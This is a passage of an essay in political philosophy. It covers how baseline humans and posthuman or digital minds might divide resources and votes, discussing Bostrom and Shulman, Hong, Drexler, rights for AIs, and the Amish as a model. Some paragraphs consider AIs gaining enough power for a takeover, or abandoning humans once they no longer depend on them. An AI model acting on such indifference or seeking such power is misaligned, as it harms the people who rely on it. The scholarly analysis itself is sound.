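Neither reason is very strong. Three levels are few to extrapolate from, and they fit Buchanan's view equally well. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can answer for what they do. Each step added a new kind of capacity, whereas Agar's next step might only add more of one that persons already have. Deferring to posthumans would mean letting them judge their own case, and humans have often sincerely believed that they ranked above other humans. An AI's testimony might also reflect what its developer wanted it to say. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that developers may be under pressure to shape what AIs say they believe to play down questions about their moral status, and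 a developer who wanted the opposite answer could presumably train for that too.

A puzzle in McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) may help the valley more. Most people would allow doctors to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but almost nobody would allow them to kill a human whose mental capacities, from birth, were no greater than the chimpanzee's. McMahan thinks no one has satisfactorily reconciled these beliefs. But anyone confident that the disabled human has full moral status must think that status rests at least partly on something other than mental capacity, and then it's unclear why extra capacity should give a posthuman higher status. Buchanan's account, which ties status to the capacity for accountability, can't explain the disabled human's status either.

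If Buchanan is right, posthumans may not treat the farmer as humans treat laboratory monkeys. But this wouldn't affect the argument about super-beneficiaries, which doesn't assume that they have a higher status.

### Is it wrong to create them?

Agar thinks that beings with a higher moral status than humans are possible, and that we should therefore avoid creating them. Agar assumes that these "post-persons" would treat humans exactly as humans deserve, but they would still be dangerous, because once they existed humans would deserve less protection than they do now.

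At present, we may not kill one person in an experiment to bring great benefits to others. This could be because persons can reason, which would still be true if post-persons existed, or because persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which would not. Agar favours the second explanation because it matches how people treat living things of lower status. They feed carrots to rabbits, and they run painful experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for humans. Humans, as the closest relatives of post-persons, might be the ideal test subjects for some post-person illnesses. Agar calls such cases supreme opportunities and expects them to arise much more often than emergencies. He doesn't expect humans to get much in return, since a monkey with Parkinson's disease doesn't get the new drug until every human patient has had it. We have no duty to create beings with such needs, so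 we can avoid the problem by not creating them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that the comparison with monkeys fails because people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is a world in which people treat monkeys only as morality allows, which might include compensating them fully for any harm. It isn't obvious that monkeys in that world would be worse off than if humans had never existed.

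Douglas adds that creating post-persons might be permissible even if humans did lose by it. If an observer could add persons to a world that had only animals, the animals would be worse off, but many of the new people would have rich lives, and it is far from clear that the observer should refuse. The case is stronger when existing people become post-persons, because the change benefits people who already exist.

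The first reply seriously weakens Agar's prediction. The second may well be right, but it doesn't help the people of the valley, who would be in the position of the animals. Both sides also focus on what status alone would permit. On many moral theories, a promise by posthumans never to sacrifice baseline humans would count even where a difference in status would otherwise have allowed the sacrifice. That is a reason to agree on protections before anyone has to decide whether Agar is right about status. Agar's own remedy would require limits on cognitive enhancement everywhere, including for people who badly want it, and Tegmark's doubts about enforcing a broad ban apply to that remedy.

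### Why not replace everyone?

If super-beneficiaries exist, a theory based only on well-being may recommend phasing humans out. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) shows how hard this is to avoid. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times that human's well-being. Replacing the human with the ten raises both total and average well-being. The replacement is also better under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, because ten very happy lives add more value than one happy life even after a discount. Since each replacement is an improvement on these views, the best world has no humans left.

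On strong person-affecting views, replacing humans with posthumans would not make the world better, because one world can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and nobody gains from these replacements. But on these views, the world without humans can't be worse either.

Hong wants a theory that can, and proposes giving priority to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals. The value of a world is then

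*g*(total well-being of humans) + *g*(total well-being of super-beneficiaries),

where *g* rises more and more slowly, so that each extra unit of well-being adds less if the group already has a lot. Suppose super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, *g* is the square root, and humans get a share *x* of all resources. The value is then √*x* + √(1000(1 − *x*)), which is greatest when the super-beneficiaries have 1,000 times as much as the humans. That gives humans about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get about 0.01%. If *g* is a logarithm, the best split is half each, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

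So the result depends almost entirely on *g*, which Hong leaves open, and the range is even wider than these examples suggest. If *g* is minus one divided by the group's well-being, a function that also rises more and more slowly, humans should get about 97% in the first case. With the square root, the human share keeps shrinking as posthumans improve, which is awkward for a settlement that is supposed to last. At a millionfold advantage, the human share falls to one part in a million.

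The choice of groups matters just as much. If each person is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. Either way, the case for replacement returns. Hong suggests counting the divisions that help explain large differences in well-being, and the division between humans and super-beneficiaries surely qualifies. But many posthumans will have started out as humans. If "humanity" includes them, it could flourish as a group after the last baseline human had gone. Baseline humans are safe under this theory only if they count as a group of their own.

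Hong acknowledges another awkward result, which is that the theory can favour adding one mediocre life to a tiny royal elite over doubling the well-being of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, if that population already has more total well-being than the elite. Hong proposes a possible repair, but is also willing to accept the result, because "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival." That won't persuade anyone who doubts that human survival justifies such sacrifices. Hong has shown that a theory based only on well-being can protect humanity, but the theory was designed for that purpose.

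### The 99.99% compromise

The two sides may not need to agree, because the division mentioned earlier, with 0.01% for humans and the rest for super-beneficiaries, does well by both standards. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with giving everything to humans or everything to super-beneficiaries. The scores below are based on their estimates, with 100 for the best of the three policies by each standard. The last row is a coin toss between the first two.

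| Policy | Score by total well-being | Score by ordinary human standards |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans | About 0 | 100 |
| All to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99 | 90 |
| Even gamble between the first two | About 50 | 50 |

The compromise is far better than the gamble by both standards. Someone who judged by human standards would gamble only with a better than 90% chance of winning everything. Someone who cared only about total well-being would need a better than 99.99% chance. The compromise is therefore attractive to almost anyone unsure which side will win, and to anyone unsure which standard is right. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against creating superhumanly miserable minds, since humans can flourish without them and preventing them is good on almost every moral view.

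They also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

### Do humans really lose so little?

The compromise depends on the figure of 90 in the table. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they got from 0.01% of the resources to 90% of the benefit, beyond mentioning the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. The post suggests that they may have diminishing returns in mind, meaning that extra wealth adds little once everyone is very rich.

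Suppose human welfare is logarithmic, so that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of welfare. Let one unit be the wealth needed to keep everyone now alive at bare subsistence, count welfare at that level as zero, and suppose the future contains 10⁴⁰ units. Humans would be 40 tenfold steps above subsistence if they had all of it, and 36 steps above if they had 0.01% of it, or 10³⁶ units. The smaller share would therefore give them 36/40, or 90%, of the welfare they would get from having everything, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

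If welfare were instead linear, so that twice the wealth was twice as good, 0.01% of the wealth would give humans 0.01% of the welfare, and they should much prefer a coin toss for everything. If both sides had linear welfare, no division could be better for both than an even gamble. The deal is possible because humans have less and less use for additional resources.

The figure also depends on the world being extraordinarily rich. With only 10¹⁰ units, a 0.01% share would yield 60% of the maximum, and with 10⁴ units it would leave humans at bare subsistence. As a rough check on 10⁴⁰, the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and a human body runs on about 100, so the sun's energy could in principle sustain some 500 trillion times the present population. If the universe has between 10²² and 10²⁴ stars, and they were all like the sun and within reach, there would be between 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ units,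 and the share would be worth about 89% of the maximum. Most stars are dimmer than the sun and many are out of reach, but because the scale is logarithmic, losing another factor of a million would still leave about 87%.

It is harder to know whether human welfare is logarithmic in wealth. According to the forum post, Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* raised the possibility that future people would find new, resource-intensive ways to live extremely well, so large increases in wealth might still matter. The answer probably differs between the valley and its neighbours. A farmer who wants eighty good years in a human body will run out of uses for wealth long before she owns a galaxy, so she may lose nothing under the compromise. Her posthuman daughter over the ridge can spend almost any amount on running faster, with nearly proportional returns until she approaches the limits of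 the technology. A share of 0.01% is therefore generous to people who stay baseline but much less so to those who transform. If the two groups have to divide that share, the farmers could end up competing for it with their own relatives.

A fixed 0.01% share would be a fortune in a galactic economy, but if it took effect next year, almost everyone would starve. The valley needs a guaranteed absolute amount until the economy has grown enough for a percentage to be safe.

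### How much is the minimum?

In their *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is an absolute level, that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. The third is that humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, and spread this share widely.

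One quadrillionth for each of eight billion people comes to 0.0008% of the total. The 0.01% in the compromise is about twelve times as much, and 10% is 12,500 times as much. The table applies the same assumption of 10⁴⁰ units in each case.

| Humanity's share | Welfare if logarithmic | Welfare if linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% (a quadrillionth each) | 87% of maximum | 0.0008% |
| 0.01% (the compromise) | 90% | 0.01% |
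| 10% | 97.5% | 10% |

If welfare is logarithmic, raising humans' share from the smallest option to the 0.01% compromise increases their welfare by almost three points and lowers the super-beneficiaries' welfare by less than a hundredth of a point. Raising it further to 10% gives humans another 7.5 points but takes about ten from the super-beneficiaries. The argument that nearly everyone can have nearly everything they want therefore supports a 0.01% share much better than a 10% share.

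Even a tiny fraction of the universe would be a large amount. If every star were accessible, a person who received one quadrillionth of them would have between ten million and a billion stars. Nobody would need 10% of the universe to live well as a baseline human, so a share that large must have some other justification, such as giving people a say in what the universe becomes or leaving room for descendants who become posthuman. Bostrom and Shulman think the dead might also have a claim, since the living could still carry out their wishes, and suggest that past generations should get more than 1% of whatever humanity receives.

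A minimum per person works only if somebody limits who counts as a person. If a quadrillion digital minds were each guaranteed a quadrillionth of all resources, they would use up everything. Votes and a basic income have the same problem. Reserving a share for humanity as a whole avoids this problem, although the valley's part would still shrink if other humans had many more children.

The order could instead aim only to leave humans no worse off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) defines the share that would leave humans as well off as before AI, when they had all the resources but used them less productively. The more productive AI makes those resources, the smaller this share can be. This is a very low standard, because humans would gain nothing from an enormous increase in wealth. In the paper's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources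 only to pay for what they provide, so setting the right share may not be enough to make anyone keep to it.

A settlement also has to specify which resources each side gets. The farmers need soil, water and sunlight in one particular place, so a title to 0.01% of a distant galaxy would be useless to them. Bostrom and Shulman observe that those who value total well-being have no preference about when or where it occurs, so their influence could be mostly over faraway galaxies in the distant future. Baseline humans could then keep nearby resources, and anyone willing to wait would lose little.

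### Tradeable rights to space

One proposal would divide the resources of space before anyone has taken them. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive an idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) called Inheritance Day. On a chosen date, every human alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in the universe, with permanent ownership and the right to sell. This would happen only once, so people born later would depend on what their parents or others passed on to them.

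People have mostly earned their living by selling their skills, and once machines do everything better, those skills may be worth little or nothing. But an economy that productive would grow extremely fast and pay enormous returns to anyone who owned capital, so humans could live well if they owned some before the change. Giving out resources that nobody owns yet should meet less resistance than taxing existing owners. It would also prevent a wasteful race to occupy space, which posthumans would win.

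Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share of space, because people value different things. With two parties, one can divide and the other choose, but this gets much harder with billions. They mention Poland's move away from communism as a possible model. The government put shares in state enterprises into competing funds and gave 27 million people vouchers for those funds, so nobody had to decide what each enterprise was worth to each citizen.

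They also worry that people with no experience of managing wealth would make terrible decisions in the first week. They suggest handing over a little of the wealth at once and holding the rest in trust, to be released gradually, as rich parents do for young heirs.

Inheritance Day is far more generous to humans than the other divisions because it gives them everything that is still unclaimed. If that is nearly the whole accessible universe, each person's share would be about 125,000 times Bostrom and Shulman's minimum of one quadrillionth. A person could sell almost all of that share to posthumans, who have more use for it, and still have more than the minimum. Voluntary trade might therefore lead to something like the 99.99% compromise without anyone having to choose the percentage, and humans would be paid for what they gave up.

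The distribution has to happen while humans are still the only claimants, although that is also when they have the least reason to think they need it. If digital minds already existed, leaving them out would be hard to defend. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. Under that principle, an upload of a farmer would have as good a claim as the farmer. But if digital minds were included, anyone who could afford the hardware would make as many copies as possible just before the distribution.

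The right to sell shares makes the scheme efficient but also a poor way to protect the valley. A couple might sell their entire share to pay for a cure, leaving their grandchildren with no inheritance in an economy that did not need their work. A trust that paid out only income would prevent this, and so would joint ownership by the town, with the land never for sale. Residents could then trade away distant stars as they liked. Drexler wrote that the plan could support lasting diversity, provided that automated defence systems, or "active shields", protected people from aggression and theft.

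## Could both groups live under one political system?

If baseline humans and digital minds are citizens of one state, its voters can undo any division of resources an earlier generation agreed on. Liberal democracies give each adult one vote, pay benefits without discriminating between citizens, and let people decide how many children to have. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these principles conflict once some citizens can copy themselves. The conflict arises even if no digital mind benefits far more from the same resources than a human does, because it depends only on the number of minds.

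### Twenty-three months

Suppose a state has eight billion human citizens and one million digital ones, and the digital population doubles every month while the human population stays constant. Every citizen votes and receives an equal basic income from a fixed budget.

| Month | Digital minds | Humans' share of votes | Basic income, compared with month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% | 100% |
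| 10 | 1 billion | 89% | 89% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 49% | 49% |
| 16 | 66 billion | 11% | 11% |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Humans still have a comfortable majority after ten months. By month 12 they have lost the two-thirds of votes that many constitutions require for an amendment, and by month 13 they are a minority. By month 23, an income that began at $1,000 a month is worth 95 cents, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but would leave a human to starve.

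A growing budget wouldn't help much unless it grew as fast as the population. If the budget doubled every year, the income in month 23 would still be less than half a percent of its starting level. The new minds would pay taxes, but if competition pushed their wages down to the cost of running them, there would be little to tax. Paying people according to how much they benefit would be even worse for humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

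Doubling every month is faster than the typical expert forecast once there are a million digital minds. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to match the combined capacity for well-being of a thousand humans one year after the first digital mind, a million after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Respondents counted only minds with roughly a human's capacity or more. These forecasts imply doubling about every five weeks between a thousand and a million, every three and a half months between a million and a billion, and every six months between a billion and a trillion. If each mind had a human's capacity and one vote, humans would cast less than 1% of the votes after ten years.

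Some respondents expected much slower growth, which raised the average answer for a trillion to about 500 years, excluding those who said it would never happen. They cited shortages of chips and energy, and possible government limits on production. Others argued that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever made the first digital mind could soon run thousands or millions of copies. Slower growth gives humans more time to change the rules, but they eventually lose their majority if the digital population keeps growing faster than theirs.

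### A majority without votes

The state could avoid all this by refusing to give digital minds the vote, and the survey suggests that many people would want it to. The median respondent expected that in the tenth year after the first digital mind, half of human citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would favour civil rights. Respondents gave a median probability of 70% that at least 10,000 digital minds would by then be persistently demanding civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote, but only 37.5% that digital minds' rights would be among the five most contentious issues in American politics.

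Together, these forecasts describe a population with the moral weight of a trillion humans and hardly any political rights. Some legislators have already tried to rule out such rights. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) reports that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills denying legal personhood to AI systems.

Doubt about whether digital minds are conscious doesn't obviously justify excluding them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) counts disenfranchisement among the wrongs an emulated human could suffer, and argues that even a 1% chance that she has interests like ours means her treatment needs a justification. Airlines aren't allowed to impose risks anywhere near that large on their passengers. Exclusion would also be dangerous in the valley, because it would give the stronger group a serious grievance and no lawful way to pursue it.

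### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They imagine that people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. A few people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and the welfare system would soon be bankrupt. Societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs or by issuing a fixed quota of permits. If people could also duplicate themselves, whoever could afford the most clones might win elections, so people might have to share a single vote with their copies.

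A bond protects only the budget. At a 5% return, for example, a bond worth twenty years of basic income would pay that income forever, but a rich person could still post a million bonds and get a million voters. Sharing votes protects elections but not the budget.

A quota protects both, but it has to be much tighter than the biological limit on human reproduction. Suppose each person may create one new person a year, about the most a woman can have through pregnancy. Digital minds that used their full allowance would double every year and outnumber humans after 13 years instead of 13 months. If the quota held their growth to 1% a year and the human population stayed constant, they would take about 900 years to outnumber humans.

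Enforcement would also have to be nearly perfect. If a single unlicensed mind found enough hardware and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 months. This is one reason Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor any computer that could house a digital mind, including private ones. They suggest a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the visit.

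Vote-sharing passes the test less easily than a quota does. If the original million digital minds divided their votes among all their copies, in month 23 over 99.9% of the population would cast about 0.01% of the votes. A woman's copy never agreed to share a vote with her. Sharing might seem fair on the day the copy is made, when the woman knows the terms and the two agree about almost everything, but after fifty years apart they may have little in common. We don't make parents share their votes with their grown-up children. If the babies from the reactor grew up, most of us would probably let them vote and blame the state for not limiting their numbers.

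Vote-sharing also requires every mind to have a creator who can vote. The survey's respondents expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade, and companies can't vote. A company could also avoid a rule about copies by designing new minds that differed in many ways but all supported the same party. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that, once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify "one person, one vote". I would regulate their creation if possible, because changing voting rights penalises minds for how they were made.

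Bostrom and Shulman do allow such penalties in one case. If someone illegally mass-produces copies, the state might limit the copies' political power so that nobody profits from the crime. This penalizes copies who did nothing wrong, but otherwise anyone willing to exceed the quota on copies could win an election by creating voters.

### Are privileges for baseline humans discrimination?

Shulman and Bostrom's rule gives the same moral status to beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience, regardless of what they run on (the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination) or how they came into existence (the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination).

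Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient will benefit more, and parents may favour their own children. Bostrom and Shulman think the ease of copying digital minds could likewise justify special rules for their reproduction.

Some privileges for the valley are easy to justify. Its farmers need soil and water, so the state can reserve these for them without ranking them above anybody else. A quota on everyone who can copy themselves is also justifiable, even though it would never affect a farmer. But suppose the state gave each biological human a thousand votes and everyone else one. A farmer who was uploaded and permanently gave up the ability to copy herself would lose 999 votes because of what she runs on, even though no difference in her needs or abilities would explain the loss.

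It is less clear whether the valley's residents could refuse to let her live there. They could avoid the problem by admitting anyone who accepted the valley's limits, such as having one body, making no copies and thinking at human speed. Residents who wanted only biological neighbours would need another argument, perhaps the one religious communities use to justify choosing their own members.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two general defences of human privilege. On some contractarian theories, which base justice on what parties would agree to, humans could claim a large share of resources if they were much more powerful than digital minds. This defence would stop protecting the valley's humans once they lost that power, which is when they would need it most. The second defence is that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer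 foreigners. But a digital mind that has run the town's clinic for twenty years belongs to the community more than a human stranger on another continent. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, and ask whether human privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Shulman and Bostrom still think the privileges could be defensible as a compromise that avoids conflict and allows for moral uncertainty. To keep the compromise stable, they suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold it. Humans could then be outvoted in every election and still keep their rights. The proposal does badly when judged by what we would accept for humans, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them loyal to the existing order. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer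 has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their children's to chance. That is true, but it doesn't follow that programmers may choose whichever preferences suit them. The loyal voters would also be mass-produced supporters of a cause, which Shulman and Bostrom want society to guard against.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* says that its non-discrimination principles "may require circumscription" to allow for a politically feasible and broadly acceptable society. Baseline humans should be wary of this exception, because once digital minds are the majority, they could use it to argue that equal rights for humans are no longer feasible.

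### Rights made for humans

Zack Davis thinks the problem is more basic than which rights to adjust. In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, he objects that Bostrom and Shulman apply something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts won't fit. Ideas such as consent and exploitation developed among animals that evolved to survive and reproduce, and therefore resent being forced to serve someone else. But an AI's designers choose what it wants, and so what it would consent to.

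Davis gives the example of a Senate campaign that trains AIs to argue for its candidate on social media. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting, with increasingly strained arguments. Bostrom and Shulman would adapt the AIs' freedom of speech to their superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict billionaires. Davis replies that for a mind shaped entirely by success at persuasion, being silenced might feel the way suffocation feels to us, and that the right to free speech was never designed to deal with that. He thinks the real mistake was to create minds that want something we don't want to happen.

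The same objection applies to voting. A vote lets a citizen protect interests that the government might ignore, but if a company has designed a mind's political interests, giving that mind a vote in effect gives the company another one. The objection is weaker for uploads and enhanced humans, who start with ordinary human wants and still know what it is to be exploited.

Davis also suspects that people cooperate and feel obliged to repay each other partly because their ancestors lived without large differences in power. Humans have rarely extended this cooperation and reciprocity to other species whose land or meat they wanted. If he is right, a constitution that relies on a sense of fair play may work only while the parties are roughly equal in power.

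In a reply below the post, someone who appears to be a co-author of the *Propositions* calls them the "wreckage of an abandoned book project". The commenter accepts that analogies with present-day society may work poorly, but suggests that reasoning from first principles could be just as error-prone or worse. Davis offers no replacement for rights, so his objection is a better reason to be careful about which minds we create than to abandon rights for minds that already exist.

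### One contract for everyone

*Against Coercion* proposes a single legal order called the Synthetic Social Contract. AIs would be legal persons with the inalienable property described earlier and a right to continuity, which would make deleting an AI a crime. In return, they would pay taxes and be liable for their actions. The state would extend these rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted.

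The paper argues that AIs would keep to the contract because they rely on humans to keep the electricity, supply chains and legal system running, so human flourishing would be in their interest. It concedes that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical operations with robots, but replies that starting a war would still put the AI's survival at risk when it could have peace. This second argument works only while humans or their allies could do serious damage.

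Even while the dependence lasts, it protects only the people the AIs need. AIs that need technicians to run power stations have a reason to look after those technicians. The valley's farmers maintain nothing the AIs use, so the AIs could let the valley disappear without risking their electricity supply.

The paper also leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves. If every copy has an inalienable right to the computing resources it needs, making a copy creates a permanent claim on hardware. In month 23 of the example, the state would face 8.4 trillion such claims and could not lawfully delete anyone, so it would need to limit copying before it granted these rights. That limit would be hard to reconcile with the paper's principle that the law should judge how AIs behave and leave their inner workings alone, as it does with human brains. An AI could make a million copies inside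 its own computer before any of them did anything an outsider could see.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for negative rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. These don't require a vote or a share of the budget, so copying digital people threatens them less. But the paper warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. If a trillion digital minds could own property, they might be able to control the economy even without votes.

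### Two constitutions

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that existing principles can govern both groups. They start from John Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone who has a sense of justice and can form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI could meet both conditions without feeling anything, so some AIs that aren't digital minds could still be citizens. They don't think any current AI qualifies.

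Rawls also thought that justice has a point only when people are similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest, and when resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Artificial persons who can copy themselves and live indefinitely may not meet these conditions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city. They also doubt that humans can imagine the life of an artificial person well enough to judge which rules would be fair to one, though an AI trained on human writing may understand the human position fairly well.

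They therefore ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or relate to each other as two peoples under something like international law. They also ask whether members of either group could opt into the other's constitution, and whether each group would need its own principles of justice. They leave all these questions open.

Two constitutions would solve the problem in the table. The digital minds could make any number of copies and would dilute only their own votes and basic income. The valley's residents could keep one person, one vote without limiting anybody's reproduction, provided their order had its own resources.

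Letting humans join the digital order gives them the right of exit that the settlement is supposed to guarantee. Letting digital minds freely join the human order is harder to arrange, because a trillion of them could arrive in a week and outvote everyone already there. The human order would need to limit immigration, as states do today, but it could apply the same terms to biological and digital newcomers.

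The two orders would still have to make some decisions together, for example if they shared a power supply or if a farmer's digital daughter stood to inherit his field. If each person had one vote, baseline humans would again have only 0.1% of the votes. If each order had one vote, neither could act without the other's consent, so a thousandth of the population could block everyone else. Baseline humans would prefer the second rule, but the digital order would need a reason to accept it.

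## What do the Amish show about living apart from a more powerful society?

The Amish live among a population about a thousand times larger, which could outvote or overpower them. They are a Christian group that grew out of sixteenth-century Swiss Anabaptism. They travel by horse and buggy and believe that salvation requires a life apart from the modern world. The *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. The Amish can't protect themselves by force, and their religion forbids them to try, so their growth is some evidence that a weak group can live safely beside a strong one.

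### Rules that each congregation sets

The Amish have no central authority. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules about matters such as clothing, technology and leisure. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, Old Order Amish may not own cars, televisions or personal computers, use electricity from the public grid, attend high school, join the military or file for divorce. Church leaders update the rules as new issues come up, and each congregation affirms its Ordnung twice a year.

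The sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, describes the Amish as "negotiating with modernity". A 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore, summarised on the website Peaceful Societies, found that they do this by asking whether a device would harm the community's values and by using technology, or the lack of it, to stay distinct from their neighbours.

A car lets its owner show off and leave the community behind, whereas buggies all go at ten or twelve miles an hour and look much alike. But an Amish man may hire an outsider to drive him somewhere. Nolt (2015), in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that Amish churches most fear technology's power to make people independent. Someone who hires a driver still has to rely on another person.

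The Amish treat electricity similarly. Their carpentry shops run tools on compressed air from diesel engines, which keeps the shops in business without bringing the outside world into the home. One minister said that nobody had yet "figured out how to run a television with an air compressor". Some districts now allow inverters, which can turn a diesel engine's output into ordinary current for an adding machine, though that current could also power a television.

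Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a phone designed to suit one settlement's rules. About a hundred construction crews left the settlement each day and needed to make calls, but ministers worried that private texting would lead to affairs and that smartphones would lead to pornography. This black-box phone is a landline phone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network, and it draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the call, and it is too bulky to carry.

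People often break these rules. Ems kept meeting people who owned mobile phones although their churches forbade it, and one of her closest contacts was a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as flexibility more than hypocrisy, because families and churches keep discussing what proper use means. The valley would find it harder to be this flexible about enhancement. A man who regrets his phone can throw it away, but a memory implant might change his judgment about whether to give it up.

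Young people choose in their late teens or early twenties whether to join an Amish church through baptism, at which they promise to obey the church for life. If they break the promise and refuse to repent, the congregation may vote to excommunicate them, and shunning usually follows. Practices vary, but members may be forbidden to eat at the same table as the offender or to accept rides or goods from them, and the estrangement can last a lifetime. Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* notes that people who leave before baptism face no such discipline, and that excommunicated members can always return if they confess and reform.

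People born in the valley would never have signed Nozick's entry contract. Amish adult baptism would fix this, because everyone raised in the community has to decide as a young adult whether to accept its terms.

### How many stay

The Amish do very well on the test of whether members keep choosing the domain. The population profile reports that, on average, at least 85% of Amish children join the church. Researchers usually rely on church directories, where families report what became of their adult children. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used the 1993 directory for the Geauga settlement in Ohio to classify 3,768 adult children. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, but only 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967 had.

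The method has some weaknesses. Parents didn't report every child's status, and 29% of the people counted as having left were missing from the records, so some may have been still Amish but living elsewhere. The directory also doesn't distinguish people who declined baptism from people who broke their vows. Some of the youngest group may have left after 1993, although most people who leave do so early in adulthood.

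The fall is surprising because Amish men were giving up farming at the same time. In Geauga, farmers made up 31% of male heads of household in 1973 and 17% in 1993, while more men took jobs in factories and construction. Greksa and Korbin found that the extra contact with outsiders in these jobs didn't lead more people to leave, though they note that the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania showed the opposite pattern.

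Stricter Amish groups seem to keep more of their children. A news story, MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, reports that fewer than 6% of children leave in more traditional families, compared with about half in the most progressive ones. Kraybill attributes this to conservative Amish living in more secluded places and finding the outside world intimidating, whereas progressive families already live much like related groups that drive cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. If that is right, the valley might find it easier to keep its people, because posthuman life would seem stranger to them than anything an Amish teenager faces. But the posthumans would also offer a longer life, which is a much stronger reason to leave than being able to drive a car.

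The Amish also have large families. The demographer Cory Anderson, whose data cover roughly 90% of the Amish population, told Penn State that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children. If 85% of those children stay, about 5.2 per woman remain Amish. Since roughly two are enough to replace the parents, the Amish could lose two-thirds of every generation without shrinking.

A settlement that copied Amish customs but not Amish birth rates could keep most of its children and still slowly disappear. Suppose the valley also kept 85% of its children, but its women had only two each. Each generation would be 15% smaller than the last, and after ten generations only a fifth of the population would be left. At the American average, which Anderson gives as 1.5 children, the population would fall that far in fewer than four generations. Newcomers probably wouldn't make up the difference, since Anderson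 found only 154 people who had converted to the Amish in the past 70 or 80 years.

### Exemptions, and when the Amish lost

The American government took a long time to leave the Amish alone. One conflict was over Social Security, the federal system of pensions and other benefits, which the Amish objected to because they believe they must provide for their own. Capitalism Magazine's *The Amish Against The Feds* (2000), an account hostile to the tax authorities, reports that agents seized three horses from the farmer Valentine Byler after he refused to pay $308.96 in back taxes, and that the seizure caused a national uproar.

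Congress created an exemption from Social Security taxes in 1965. It covers self-employed members of certain religious faiths (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). The sect must have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and make reasonable provision for its dependent members, and the individual must give up all benefits. The Social Security Administration enforced the waiver of benefits against an Amish man who later applied for a pension and said nobody had told him about that condition. In *Borntrager v. Comm'r*, the tax authorities denied the exemption to a man who had been excommunicated. Because the exemption depends on belonging to an approved group, expulsion from the church can have legal consequences. A community founded in 2050 by people who decline enhancement could never qualify under the 1950 rule.

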